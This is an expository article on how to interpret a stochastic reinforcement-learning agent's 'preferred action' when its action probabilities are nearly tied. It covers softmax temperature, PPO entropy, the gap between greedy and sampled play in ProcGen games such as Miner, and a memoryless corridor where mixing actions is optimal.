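# Explaining what a stochastic agent prefers when its action probabilities are nearly tied

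## Stochastic policies, near ties and the meanings of "preferred action"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Developers use it to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and in the later stages of training language models. In each situation, many of these agents assign a probability to every available action and draw one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to tell people why such agents act as they do, and most of their methods explain "the action the agent prefers".

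The phrase "preferred action" is clear when one action has a probability of 0.95. When the two leading actions have probabilities of 0.27 and 0.26, it could mean several things, or nothing. Such near ties should be common. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, observed that for many tasks, a robot's immediate action makes little difference to the outcome in most situations. For example, a self-driving car alone on a highway can hold its speed, slow down slightly or drift a little to one side with similar results.

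### One state, four actions

Suppose a character in a video game stands in a low passage at the foot of a ladder. The agent that controls it receives a reward of 1 if the character reaches the exit before the clock runs out, and 0 otherwise. The state, s, is everything that affects what can happen next, such as the character's position and the time left. In this state, the agent has four possible actions. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability in each state on one action, and stochastic if it spreads the probability over more than one.

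The action value, Q(s,a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If reaching the exit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, Q(s,a) is the probability of reaching the exit.

| Action | Probability, π(a\|s) | Action value, Q(s,a) |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Walk right | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Jump right | 0.24 | 0.92 |
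| Wait | 0.23 | 0.88 |

The ceiling is so low that a jump carries the character exactly as far as a step. Walking right and jumping right therefore have the same effect in this state, which makes them equivalent actions.

Under sampled play, the agent draws each action with the policy's own probabilities, so it climbs on about 27 visits in 100. Under greedy play, it always takes the argmax action, the most probable one, so it climbs every time. (In an agent that learns values instead of probabilities, the argmax action is the one with the highest estimated value.) Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that these are two policies, which coincide only when the probabilities are sharply peaked: sampling tests the trained policy, while argmax tests a deterministic policy derived from it. At the ladder, sampled play reaches the exit with probability 0.27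 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.92 + 0.23 × 0.88, or about 0.905. If the agent climbs and then samples its later actions, the probability is 0.90. The loss is small here, but Keshari found games in which greedy play scores below chance.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and ln K when K actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The ladder state has an entropy of 1.384 nats against a maximum of ln 4 = 1.386, so by this measure the agent is about as undecided as it can be. But counting the two rightward moves as one action with probability 0.50 lowers the entropy to 1.038 nats, so a quarter of the original figure came from the choice between those two moves, which has no consequences.

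An observer who sees only the agent's actions, not its probabilities, will struggle even to find the argmax action. Over n visits to the state, the difference between the observed frequencies of climbing and walking right has a standard error of about √(0.53/n), where 0.53 is the sum of the two probabilities. The true difference is 0.01, which equals two standard errors when n is 4 × 0.53 / 0.01², or about 21,000. In a record of 1,000 visits, the standard error is still 0.023, and walking right will be ahead of climbing in roughly one in three such records.

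### From values to probabilities

Someone who can read the probabilities directly needs no samples, but still has to decide what a lead of 0.01 means. One family of methods offers an exact answer. Entropy-regularised learning pays the agent for staying random as well as for earning reward. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short derivation for a problem with a single state, where the value of an action is simply its average reward, r(a). The agent maximises

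E[r] − τ · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is a reference policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much π differs from π₀ and is zero only when the two are identical. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in value affect the action probabilities. If π₀ is uniform over K actions, the divergence equals ln K − H(π), so penalizing divergence from π₀ is equivalent to rewarding the entropy H(π).

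To find the best policy, take the candidate

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve this for r(a), put the result into the objective, and the objective becomes

τ ln Z − τ · KL(π‖π\*)

Only the second term depends on π. It costs nothing when π equals π\* and something otherwise, so π\* is the unique optimum. This is the softmax form. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another makes Z cancel, and with a uniform reference π₀ cancels too. In the notation for many states, this leaves

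ln [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] / τ

The log of the probability ratio equals the value gap divided by the temperature. Suppose two actions differ in value by 0.01. At temperature 0.1 the ratio is e^0.1, about 1.105, and the agent splits its choices 52/48. At temperature 0.01 the ratio is e, about 2.718, and the split is 73/27. The values are the same in both cases, but only the second agent appears to have a favourite. The same equation gives the value gap from the probabilities. Probabilities of 0.27 and 0.26 imply a gap of 0.0038 at temperature 0.1 and 0.00038 at temperature 0.01. Without the temperature, a lead in probability can't be converted into units of reward. The ladder agent cannot have got its probabilities this way, since climbing has the highest probability but only the third-highest value.

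A non-uniform reference policy adds its log ratio to the right-hand side. Suppose the reference favours b over a by 73 to 27, while a is worth 0.01 more at temperature 0.01. The two effects cancel, so the agent chooses 50/50 even though the actions differ in value. This matters for language models because developers often use the model from before fine-tuning as the reference.

With more than one state, "value" also includes future entropy. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state the theorem for this general case. The optimal policy still has the softmax form, but its Q includes the policy's entropy in later states as well as the reward. Consider two actions that lead to the same reward, one through a state with four equally good moves and the other through a state with a single move. With no discounting of the future, the first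 has an advantage of τ ln 4, and the agent takes it 80 per cent of the time at any temperature. The difference in entropy accounts for the whole 80/20 split, so it would be wrong to explain the split by a difference in reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no entropy term, does not determine how a policy should divide probability among equally good optimal actions. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that most problems have many optimal policies, which share the same optimal action values but may behave quite differently. Entropy can be used to choose among them. For problems with finitely many states and actions, and under a mild further condition, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) prove in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* that exactly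 one optimal policy has the highest entropy, and that it is uniform over the optimal actions in every state. An agent that is as random as it can be without giving up reward therefore gives its best actions exactly equal probabilities.

Training with an entropy bonus and slowly lowering the temperature does not always lead to this policy. Jhaveri and colleagues built a problem with three states and two actions in which the agent, as its temperature fell, dropped one of two equally optimal actions in one state because the other allowed more randomness later. They recovered the uniform policy only by using two temperatures, one for learning the values and another, falling more slowly, for turning values into probabilities.

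### Why PPO agents need not obey the identity

Many agents learn by policy gradients, which adjust the action probabilities directly. An action that turns out better than the state's average has a positive advantage, and training raises its probability. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used example. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) gives its full objective, which has a term for the advantages, a term for learning how good each state is, and an entropy bonus scaled by a coefficient. Keshari's agents use a coefficient of 0.01. This coefficient can't be read as a temperature, though it resembles one, for several reasons.

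The bonus covers only the entropy of the current state. Haarnoja and colleagues distinguish this from their own objective, which also rewards reaching states where the agent will have high entropy later. The scale of the values also shifts. The version of PPO in *Beyond Softmax* (2025) normalises the advantages within each mini-batch, the small sample of experience used for one update. If that means dividing by the batch's standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.01 acts like a temperature of 0.02 when the deviation is 2 and 0.005 when it is 0.5, so the effective temperature changes throughout training.

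PPO also limits how much the policy changes at once. The clipped objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, there is no incentive to raise an action's probability from 0.25 to above 0.30 before the next batch of experience. The probabilities therefore change gradually, and training may well end before they converge.

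Policy gradients without any entropy bonus have a further peculiarity. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that chooses among outcomes with fixed rewards. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages A, they show that

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

The current probabilities appear on the right-hand side, so a lead reinforces itself. Suppose outcomes i and j both give a reward of 1 and a third gives 0, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8 and both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2, yet the log ratio grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04 in favour of i, only because i was already more probable. Sinha and colleagues go on to call collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, even when rewards are equal. But under their own equation, if every available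 outcome gives exactly the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy keeps its initial probabilities.

Their experiments do show the effect in a less idealised setting. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, they trained an agent with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that developers also apply to language models. The agent put most of its probability on one region, even though training included entropy regularisation.

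So a policy-gradient agent's action probabilities are not a reliable guide to its action values. The agent may give very different probabilities to equally valuable actions, or nearly equal probabilities to actions with a real difference in value. PPO learns to estimate the value of each state but not of each action, so anyone who wants the action values has to obtain them separately, for instance by forcing each action many times and letting the agent continue playing.

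In some agents, action probabilities express uncertainty about which policy is right, not the value of the actions. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) treats the choice of a deterministic policy as inference, without an entropy bonus. The method assigns a probability to each candidate policy, and the chance of taking an action in a state is the total probability of the candidates that prescribe it there. In such an agent, probabilities of 0.27 and 0.26 for two actions mean that the method does not determine which plan is right. The two actions might still have very different consequences.

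### What produces a near tie

Six causes will recur, and a single state can have several of them at once.

- Equal values: two actions lead to different futures that are worth the same, so the reward gives the agent no reason to separate them.
- Equivalent actions: several names stand for one effect, and the policy divides that effect's probability among them. In the ProcGen games, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, Keshari found that 32 to 66 per cent of the policies' entropy lay on actions with identical effects.
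- Too little training: agents often start with nearly uniform probabilities, and learning may stop before a real difference in value has pulled them apart.
- An entropy bonus: the training objective pays for randomness, which holds the probabilities together even where the agent has evidence that one action is better. In states where the choice matters little, Huang and colleagues note, agents trained this way learn to act randomly.
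- Deliberate mixing: in some problems the best policy is itself random, for example against an opponent who would exploit a predictable player, or where the agent cannot tell two situations apart.
- Several distinct plans: a multimodal policy puts most of its probability on two or more different courses of action, and the near tie appears at the fork between them. Haarnoja and colleagues set out to train policies that learn all the ways of doing a task, which makes such forks an intended result.

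The numbers 0.27 and 0.26 are compatible with every item on this list, so the probabilities alone cannot identify the cause.

### What an explanation can mean by "preferred"

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action in a given state. To explain a whole policy, researchers may train a decision tree to imitate the network, or compile a policy summary, a small set of states or clips that shows a person how the agent behaves. To explain a single action, they may compute an attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributed to the output. A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image. Researchers may also look for a counterfactual, a change to the state that would have changed the agent's action.

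All of these require deciding what counts as the agent's output. A decision tree that returns one action per state keeps only the argmax. A counterfactual needs a rule for when the choice has changed, and when two actions have probabilities of 0.27 and 0.26, a trivial change to the state may reverse their order. The phrase "preferred action" obscures the decision about what counts as output, and it has at least five meanings.

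The preferred action can mean the most probable action, which is the easiest to look up. In the ladder example, that action is climbing. This reading describes greedy play correctly, but it depends on how the designers happened to define the actions. If the game had offered one rightward command instead of two, climbing would not have been the most probable action.

The most valuable action is the one with the highest Q. Walking right and jumping right tie at 0.92, so the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest action value in a state, is zero, although both are worth 0.02 more than climbing. This reading of preference depends on trustworthy action values, and those values assume that the agent plays a particular way afterwards.

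To find the most probable kind of behaviour, we group the actions before comparing them. Going right then has a total probability of 0.50, well ahead of climbing. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) applies the same reasoning to agents that hold probabilities over whole plans. If the most probable plan is only slightly ahead and the others all agree on a different next action, the agent does better to add up the probabilities of the plans that share each next action and take the action with the largest total. The weakness of this reading is that somebody has to choose the groups, and the answer depends on that choice. If climbing and going right are grouped as "leave the passage", that becomes the most probable behaviour, with probability 0.77.

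One reading of "preferred action" is the whole distribution, which singles out no action. On this reading, the agent is disposed to choose the four actions 27, 26, 24 and 23 percent of the time, and an explanation should account for those proportions. When the agent mixes actions deliberately, an explanation that covers less than the whole distribution leaves out the point of the policy.

Finally, the agent may have no preference. It is strictly indifferent between two options if it values them exactly equally, so that a small improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. The agent values walking right and jumping right equally because they have the same effect. A near tie in probability does not establish indifference, and testing for it by improving one option and observing the agent's choices is hard when the agent samples. At temperature 0.1, raising the value of one of two tied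 actions by 0.01 moves the split from 50/50 to 52/48, and an observer would need about 1,600 choices to detect the difference at two standard errors.

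## A Miner agent whose most probable actions score below chance

At the ladder, always taking the most probable action lowered the agent's success rate by about half a percentage point. The loss was much larger in Miner, a ProcGen game in which the agent digs through earth to collect diamonds and reach an exit while avoiding loose boulders that can crush it. Keshari's agents scored five times as much as a player moving at random when they drew their moves from their own probabilities, but only about half as much as the random player when they always took their most probable move.

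### Eight games under two rules

ProcGen generates levels randomly, so researchers can train an agent on one set and test it on another. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight games for 8 million steps, then tested them on 100 new levels. Two network designs and three random seeds gave six training runs per game, for a total of 48 final networks, or checkpoints. Each checkpoint played 384 episodes on the new levels by sampling its actions and another 384 by always taking the most probable action. A policy that chose uniformly at random among the 15 available actions played the same levels to provide a chance score.

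The table gives average scores on the new levels. Its last two columns give the entropy (in nats) of the agents' action probabilities before and after merging actions that have identical effects.

| Game | Random play | Sampled play | Greedy play | Entropy | Entropy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 2.08 | 0.72 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 2.26 | 0.93 |
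| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 2.57 | 1.69 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 2.08 | 0.70 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 2.33 | 1.37 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.97 | 1.32 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 2.43 | 1.66 |

In all six Miner runs, greedy play scored lower than random play and sampled play scored higher. Unfamiliar levels can't explain greedy play's low scores, because on the 200 levels the agents had trained on, greedy play scored 1.21, random play 1.24 and sampled play 7.48.

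In Heist, the agent moves through a maze to steal a gem behind locked doors. It receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, so the averages correspond to success rates of about 29 per cent for sampled play, 32 per cent for random play and 5 per cent for greedy play. Sampled play did no better than chance on new levels, although it would look skilled if compared only with greedy play. In CoinRun, sampled play was clearly better than random play, but Keshari could not distinguish greedy play from random play.

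By contrast, greedy play scored higher than sampled play in every FruitBot run and in five of the six BossFight runs. In the remaining three games, the difference was within the noise. Because the difference varies by game, no single correction factor can convert greedy scores into sampled scores.

### One behaviour under several names

ProcGen uses the same 15 actions in every game, even if a game doesn't need them all. In Miner, three of the actions move the agent left and three move it right. Suppose that in some state the agent gives each leftward action a probability of 0.15 and "up" a probability of 0.22, with the rest spread thinly over other moves. Sampled play goes left 45 per cent of the time and up 22 per cent, but greedy play always goes up because the probability of moving left is split among three actions, each less likely than "up", as happened with the rightward moves at the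 ladder.

To find out which actions were equivalent, Keshari collected 400 states per game by random play and made exact copies of each. The program tried each of the 15 actions from an identical copy of the state, then did nothing for four steps. Two actions counted as equivalent if they produced the same images and rewards over those five steps and, if the episode ended, ended it at the same point. Repeating an action from the same copy always gave the same result, so chance could not create false differences. The number of distinct actions ranged from 4 in FruitBot to 11 in StarPilot, with 5 in Miner.

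Entropy splits neatly along these lines. If c stands for a class of equivalent actions and P(c) for its total probability, then

H(actions) = H(classes) + Σ P(c) · H(actions within c)

The second term measures indecision between equivalent actions. In the example above, the three leftward actions contribute 0.45 × ln 3, or 0.49 nats, to it. In Miner, this term made up 66 per cent of the raw entropy, the highest share among the eight games. The agents' entropy fell from 2.08 to 0.72 nats once Keshari merged the actions that were equivalent in each state. An entropy of 2.08 nats corresponds to choosing evenly among eight actions, and 0.72 nats to choosing evenly between about two.

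*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) helps explain in theoretical terms where such entropy comes from. In a state with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state, an agent that maximises the entropy of its actions gives each a probability of one third, so it reaches that next state two thirds of the time. Baram and colleagues instead add to each action's probability the probabilities of all other actions with the same result, and reward the agent for the entropy computed from those sums. To find equivalent actions without copying states, they train a model to predict which action the agent took, given a state and the one that followed. In a deterministic environment, two actions are equivalent if both could have produced the same transition.

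Merged probabilities also have a weakness. An untrained agent that spreads its probability evenly over Miner's 15 actions goes left three times as often as up, because three times as many actions move it left. PPO's entropy bonus rewards the same even spread. A large merged total is good evidence of what the agent tends to do, but part of it may come from the number of actions merged.

### Raw entropy as a sign of failed training

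Practitioners log entropy during training and may take a high value to mean that the agent has not settled on a policy. Keshari tested this interpretation with thresholds of 2.0 and 2.3 nats, where the maximum possible entropy is ln 15 ≈ 2.71. The lower threshold flagged six of the eight games. In four of those six, the sampled agents were clearly better than random on new levels. BossFight was inconclusive, and Heist was the only game where the agents seemed to have learned nothing transferable.

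FruitBot is an especially clear false alarm, because its agents scored 22.89 where random play scored −2.66, yet their entropy was above the lower threshold. In a second set of runs of 25 million steps, the sampled score on the training levels rose from 24.10 to 26.88 and the entropy from 2.08 to 2.22 nats. About two thirds of the entropy was still spread over equivalent actions. The longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel, so training length was not the only change. The thresholds are Keshari's own choice, and games with entropy near 2.0 change category when the thresholds move, whereas the comparison with random play needs no threshold.

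### Taking the argmax after merging

If split preferences caused the failure in Miner, it could be fixed by adding up the probabilities within each class, picking the class with the largest total and taking that class's most probable action. Keshari wrote down how to interpret the result, then reran all 48 checkpoints under this rule. The rule chose a different class from plain argmax on 38 per cent of steps in Miner, 61 per cent in CoinRun and 73 per cent in Heist, so there were many steps where it could have improved performance.

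The average score fell in seven of the eight games, and the small gain in FruitBot was not significant. Miner's score fell from 0.60 to 0.47, CoinRun's from 3.57 to 2.71 and Heist's from 0.45 to 0.08. StarPilot's score fell by about three points, although Keshari had expected the two rules to nearly coincide there.

The test was coarser than the entropy measurement because it used a single set of action classes for each whole game. Many actions are equivalent only in some states. For example, moving left has the same result as standing still only when there is a wall on the agent's left. Merging equivalent actions state by state reduced Miner's entropy to 0.72 nats, but the per-game classes reduced it only to 1.11. The classes also came from states reached by random play, and some actions that are interchangeable there may differ in states a trained agent visits, as Keshari suspects happens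 in StarPilot.

The number of names each action has may have lowered the scores further, but the test does not isolate this effect. Heist has nine distinct actions. If these are eight directions and standing still, the six special keys, which do nothing in most of the games, count as standing still too. An agent with perfectly even probabilities would then stand still with probability 7/15, or 47 per cent, and merged argmax would never move. Heist's agents had 95 per cent of the maximum entropy, so a score of 0.08 is about what this would produce.

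Keshari's remaining explanation is that the leading action's advantage is arbitrary in some states. Greedy play still takes that action every time, so it may repeat a failing sequence of moves that random play would eventually break. These states could be rare, since Miner's merged entropy is an average and an agent can have a clear preference in most states but be nearly tied in a few. A sampling agent gets through those few with some delay, but a greedy agent that returns to the same state makes the same choice again and can be stuck there for the rest of the episode. The next section shows that greedy play can provably loop forever in a simple corridor.

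The pattern across games fits this account. FruitBot and StarPilot scroll forward whatever the agent does, and BossFight's enemy keeps moving and shooting, so an agent can hardly keep returning to the same state. In Miner and Heist, little happens until the agent moves. But the eight games differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. Keshari did not isolate the mechanism, and nobody has yet shown that loops account for the missing 5.33 points in Miner.

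Loops have been easier to observe in language models, because a repeated passage is visible in the text. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that carry out research on training language models. One agent examined the greedy answers of a model it had fine-tuned and found that 331 of the 351 answers cut off for length on a coding test were repetition loops, as were 238 of 292 on logic puzzles. The agent then trained the model by reinforcement learning on sampled answers, which rarely looped, so there were few loops to penalise. After 25 steps, the share of greedy answers cut off had not changed. To correct this, the agent generated a quarter of the training answers greedily, so that loops would occur and score zero.

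### Where greedy play does no harm

In many tasks, switching to greedy play doesn't hurt performance or even improves it. Zimmer and Weng (2019), in *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies*, trained PPO agents to control simulated robots. Each action is a list of numbers, such as the forces on the joints, which the agent draws from a bell curve around a mean. The agents did better when they always played the mean than when they sampled.

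Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, prove a limit on what such a switch can cost. If an agent adds random noise of size σ to each of d action dimensions, then

|J_D − J_A| ≤ L · √d · σ

where J_A is the expected return with the noise, J_D the return without it, and L a bound on how fast the return can change as the actions change. With L = 1, six dimensions and noise of 0.1, the two returns differ by at most 0.24. The noise must average zero and be independent from step to step. The guarantee can also be loose, because L may grow with the square of the agent's effective time horizon.

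The theorem depends on nearby actions having similar effects. This is plausible for a slightly stronger push on a joint, but it isn't guaranteed in Miner, where "left" and "up" are different moves with no action between them. When an agent gives those two moves nearly equal probabilities, its choices are not small errors around a sensible average.

Discrete actions do not always cause trouble, though. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems*, a 2026 paper on agents that choose among rules for ordering factory jobs, found similar completion times whether the agent sampled its actions or always took the most probable one. The paper explains that one rule often has nearly all the probability, and that in some states several rules pick the same job.

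Results on Atari games are more mixed. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, trained 40 PPO agents on eight games and tried eleven ways of choosing actions from the same networks. Greedy play was the best of the eleven in Boxing, Pong and Qbert, and some amount of randomness was best in the other five. That count overstates the benefit of randomness, because greedy play was compared with ten alternatives and a few of the winning margins were tiny. Greedy play scored higher than sampling with the agent's own probabilities in five games and lower in three. In Qbert, greedy play scored 3,894 and sampling scored 2,405, while in Breakout greedy play scored 154 and sampling scored 205.

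In Kung Fu Master, greedy play scored about 22,800 and ordinary sampling 13,700, but sampling at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most probable action, scored 31,300. An agent may need only a little randomness to escape loops, and may score much worse with more. Jang and colleagues propose escape from loops as one explanation but do not test it.

### Which rule researchers use

Conventions differ, so a reader can't assume which rule a published score or explanation refers to. Montenegro and colleagues say it is common practice to learn a stochastic policy and then deploy its deterministic version. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise says that language models and deep reinforcement learning agents are commonly trained with sampling, then evaluated or deployed greedily.

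Researchers who work on ProcGen do the opposite. Keshari read the released code of twelve earlier projects, from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents. Only two made this choice explicit, one in the line of code that runs the test and one through a documented setting. Three others sampled by default, and the remaining six reused the code that collects training data. Those six also reported a running average over recent episodes, during which the agent was still changing, so the score did not measure any single policy. Keshari audited only the code and does not claim that any published result is wrong.

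Keshari's agents were far from the best in ProcGen research. The main runs used one algorithm on eight of the sixteen games and lasted 8 million steps, compared with the standard 25 million for these levels. Better-trained agents might have more sharply peaked probabilities, which would make the two rules agree more often. In Heist, however, more training did not close the gap. After 25 million steps, greedy play scored 0.92 on new levels, still far below random play. On the training levels, greedy play only equalled random play, while sampled play scored twice as much. Keshari extended training in three games, but Miner was not one of them, so the study's most striking result was shown only for agents at an early stage of training.

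### Verifying the policy that samples

Engineers who want guarantees about an agent must also choose which policy to examine. Probabilistic model checking takes a system described as states and transitions and computes the exact probability that it will ever reach a certain kind of state, such as a collision. COOL-MC, an established tool for applying this method to trained agents, handled stochastic policies by following only the most probable action in each state.

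Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep the other actions. From the starting state, their program follows every action to which the agent gives a probability above zero, and repeats this for each new state it reaches. It then combines the agent's randomness with the environment's:

P(s′|s) = Σ π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a)

If the agent chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, choosing "up" contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving to that state. Combining the probabilities this way gives a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. A program called Storm computes the required probability from the chain.

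For two of the three PPO agents tested, it made no difference whether the agent sampled its actions or always took the most probable one. The chicken in Freeway crossed the road with probability 0.7, and an agent dodging obstacles on a grid collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84. In a simplified version of the climbing game Crazy Climber, the agent collided with a falling object with probability 1 when it sampled its actions, but never when it took the most probable one.

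That last figure is easy to misread because the Crazy Climber question had no time limit. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, however small. In a finite chain, an event that remains possible from every state the agent can reach is certain to happen eventually. The probability would therefore be 1 both for an agent that collides within seconds and for one that climbs safely for a million steps. The greedy result of 0 still doesn't show that the agent is safe when it samples, but a question with a time limit would show how large the danger is.

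Keeping every action also takes much more computation. The grid agent's chain grew from 625 states to 15,625, and the time needed rose from 1.5 seconds to about 22 minutes. The method requires a complete model of the environment, with discrete states and actions, and an agent without memory.

### What an explanation of the argmax action explains

Explaining the argmax action explains the greedy policy. Whether that is the right policy to explain depends on how the agent will act in use. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, used PPO to train an agent that plans maintenance for three bridges, and defined the policy under examination as deterministic. The analysis found a 3.5 per cent probability of a safety violation over 20 years, and ranked the first bridge's condition, by saliency, as more important to the agent's decisions than the other bridges' conditions. Both findings apply to an agent that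 always chooses the same plan for a given condition of the bridges, so an infrastructure manager who lets the network sample its plans would need a new analysis.

In Miner, an explanation of the argmax action would explain the moves of a player that scores 0.60. Even if it correctly identified, in every state, which parts of the image make "up" more probable than each leftward action, it would not explain how the sampling agent reaches 5.93. The sampling agent succeeds through a mixture of moves, many of which are not the most probable.

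Sampled and greedy play also visit different states. In Miner, Keshari measured an entropy of 2.08 nats over the states that sampled play visits and 1.90 over those that greedy play visits. An explainer who records an agent while it samples, then labels each frame with the argmax action, combines the states of one policy with the actions of another and describes neither correctly.

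## A corridor and rock-paper-scissors, where mixing is the best policy

Loops are only a suspected cause of the Miner agents' failure under greedy play. For a three-square corridor from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a few lines of algebra prove that an agent can have the best policy available to it and still never reach the goal if it always takes its most probable action.

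### The corridor with one reversed square

The corridor has three squares, with the goal just past the third. The agent starts in the first square, and each step gives a reward of −1. In the first and third squares, the action "right" moves the agent right and "left" moves it left, except that "left" in the first square leaves it where it is. In the second square the two actions are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left. The agent receives the same observation in all three squares and has no memory, so its policy is a single number, the probability p of choosing "right".

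An agent that always chooses "right" moves to the second square, back to the first, and so on forever. One that always chooses "left" never leaves the first square. For values of p in between, let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the expected total reward from each square:

v₁ = −1 + p·v₂ + (1 − p)·v₁

v₂ = −1 + p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1 − p)·v₂

The first equation gives v₁ = v₂ − 1/p. Putting this and the third equation into the second gives p(1 − p)·v₂ = −(3 − p), and therefore

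v₁ = −(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the expected number of steps grows without limit at both ends. Setting the derivative to zero gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0. The only root between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59, where the value is −(6 + 4√2) ≈ −11.7.

The exact mixture matters little when the two actions are about equally likely, and an agent that tosses a fair coin needs 12 steps on average. The agent does much worse when it almost always chooses the same action. Many agents that learn action values are ε-greedy, meaning they take the action with the highest estimated value except on a small fraction ε of steps, when they choose at random. With ε at 0.1, such an agent chooses "right" with probability 0.95 or 0.05, and its expected reward is about −44 or −82. These are its only options, because it must give each action the same estimated value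 in all three squares.

A policy-gradient agent can learn any probability in between. Sutton and Barto trained one on the corridor with REINFORCE, a simple method, and with a well-chosen step size its reward approached the optimum within 1,000 episodes. The 59/41 split is therefore the result of successful training, and more training would not make either action a clear favourite.

### Equal on average, unequal in every square

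This agent's action values do not support describing it as having a mild preference for "right". The table shows these values for the best policy, along with the share of its steps that the agent takes from each square. Each value assumes that the agent takes the action once and then goes back to mixing.

| Square | Share of steps | Value of "right" | Value of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | −10.95 | −12.66 |
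| Second | 35% | −12.66 | −6.12 |
| Third | 15% | −1.00 | −10.95 |
| Weighted average | | −10.10 | −10.10 |

The two averages are equal because p is at its best value. According to the policy gradient theorem, which the textbook proves, the slope of performance with respect to p is proportional to the difference between the two action values, averaged over the squares and weighted by the time spent in each. At the best p the slope is zero, so the average difference is zero too.

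For an agent that can't tell the squares apart, then, neither action is better on any single step, even though in each square one action is better by between 1.7 and 9.9 steps. In the second square the agent chooses the worse action 59 per cent of the time because it can't tell which square it is in. An observer who can see the whole corridor might mistake this for an error or a preference for going backwards.

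The textbook uses "preference" as a technical term for the number that a policy assigns to each action before a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The best policy chooses "right" √2 times as often as "left", so its preference for "right" is higher by ln √2, or about 0.35. The policy therefore prefers "right" in this technical sense, even though the two actions have exactly the same average value.

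### Hidden state and memory

An agent that can see the full state of a finite problem never needs to mix, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed that this guarantee fails when different states look the same to the agent, and that the loss from not mixing can be arbitrarily large.

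Their example has two states that look identical. Action A earns R in the first state and moves the agent to the second, where A earns −R and leaves the agent in place. Action B earns R in the second state and moves the agent to the first, where B earns −R and leaves the agent in place. An agent that always takes the same action earns R once at best and −R ever after. If R is 1 and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, its total is at best 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing A and B with equal probability gives an expected total of 0.

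Mixing is the best policy only for an agent without memory. An agent that alternates between A and B earns at least −1 + 9 = 8 in the same problem, and one that sees the state earns 10. In the corridor, an agent that can count its steps will choose right, left, right and arrive in three. Singh and colleagues say that the only reason to do without memory is to save computation. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, say that methods that use memory to work out the hidden state are notorious for the amount of computation they need. Finding the best memoryless policy can also take a lot of computation, since *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that the problem is NP-hard.

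When the state is hidden, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. Singh and colleagues prove that there may be no policy that is best from every observation at once. Similarly, no single policy is best from every square of the corridor. The best probability of "right" is 3 − √6, or about 0.55, from the second square and 1 from the third, where a single step right reaches the goal. Anyone explaining the 59 per cent therefore has to mention that the agent starts on the left.

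### Rock-paper-scissors with a larger prize for rock

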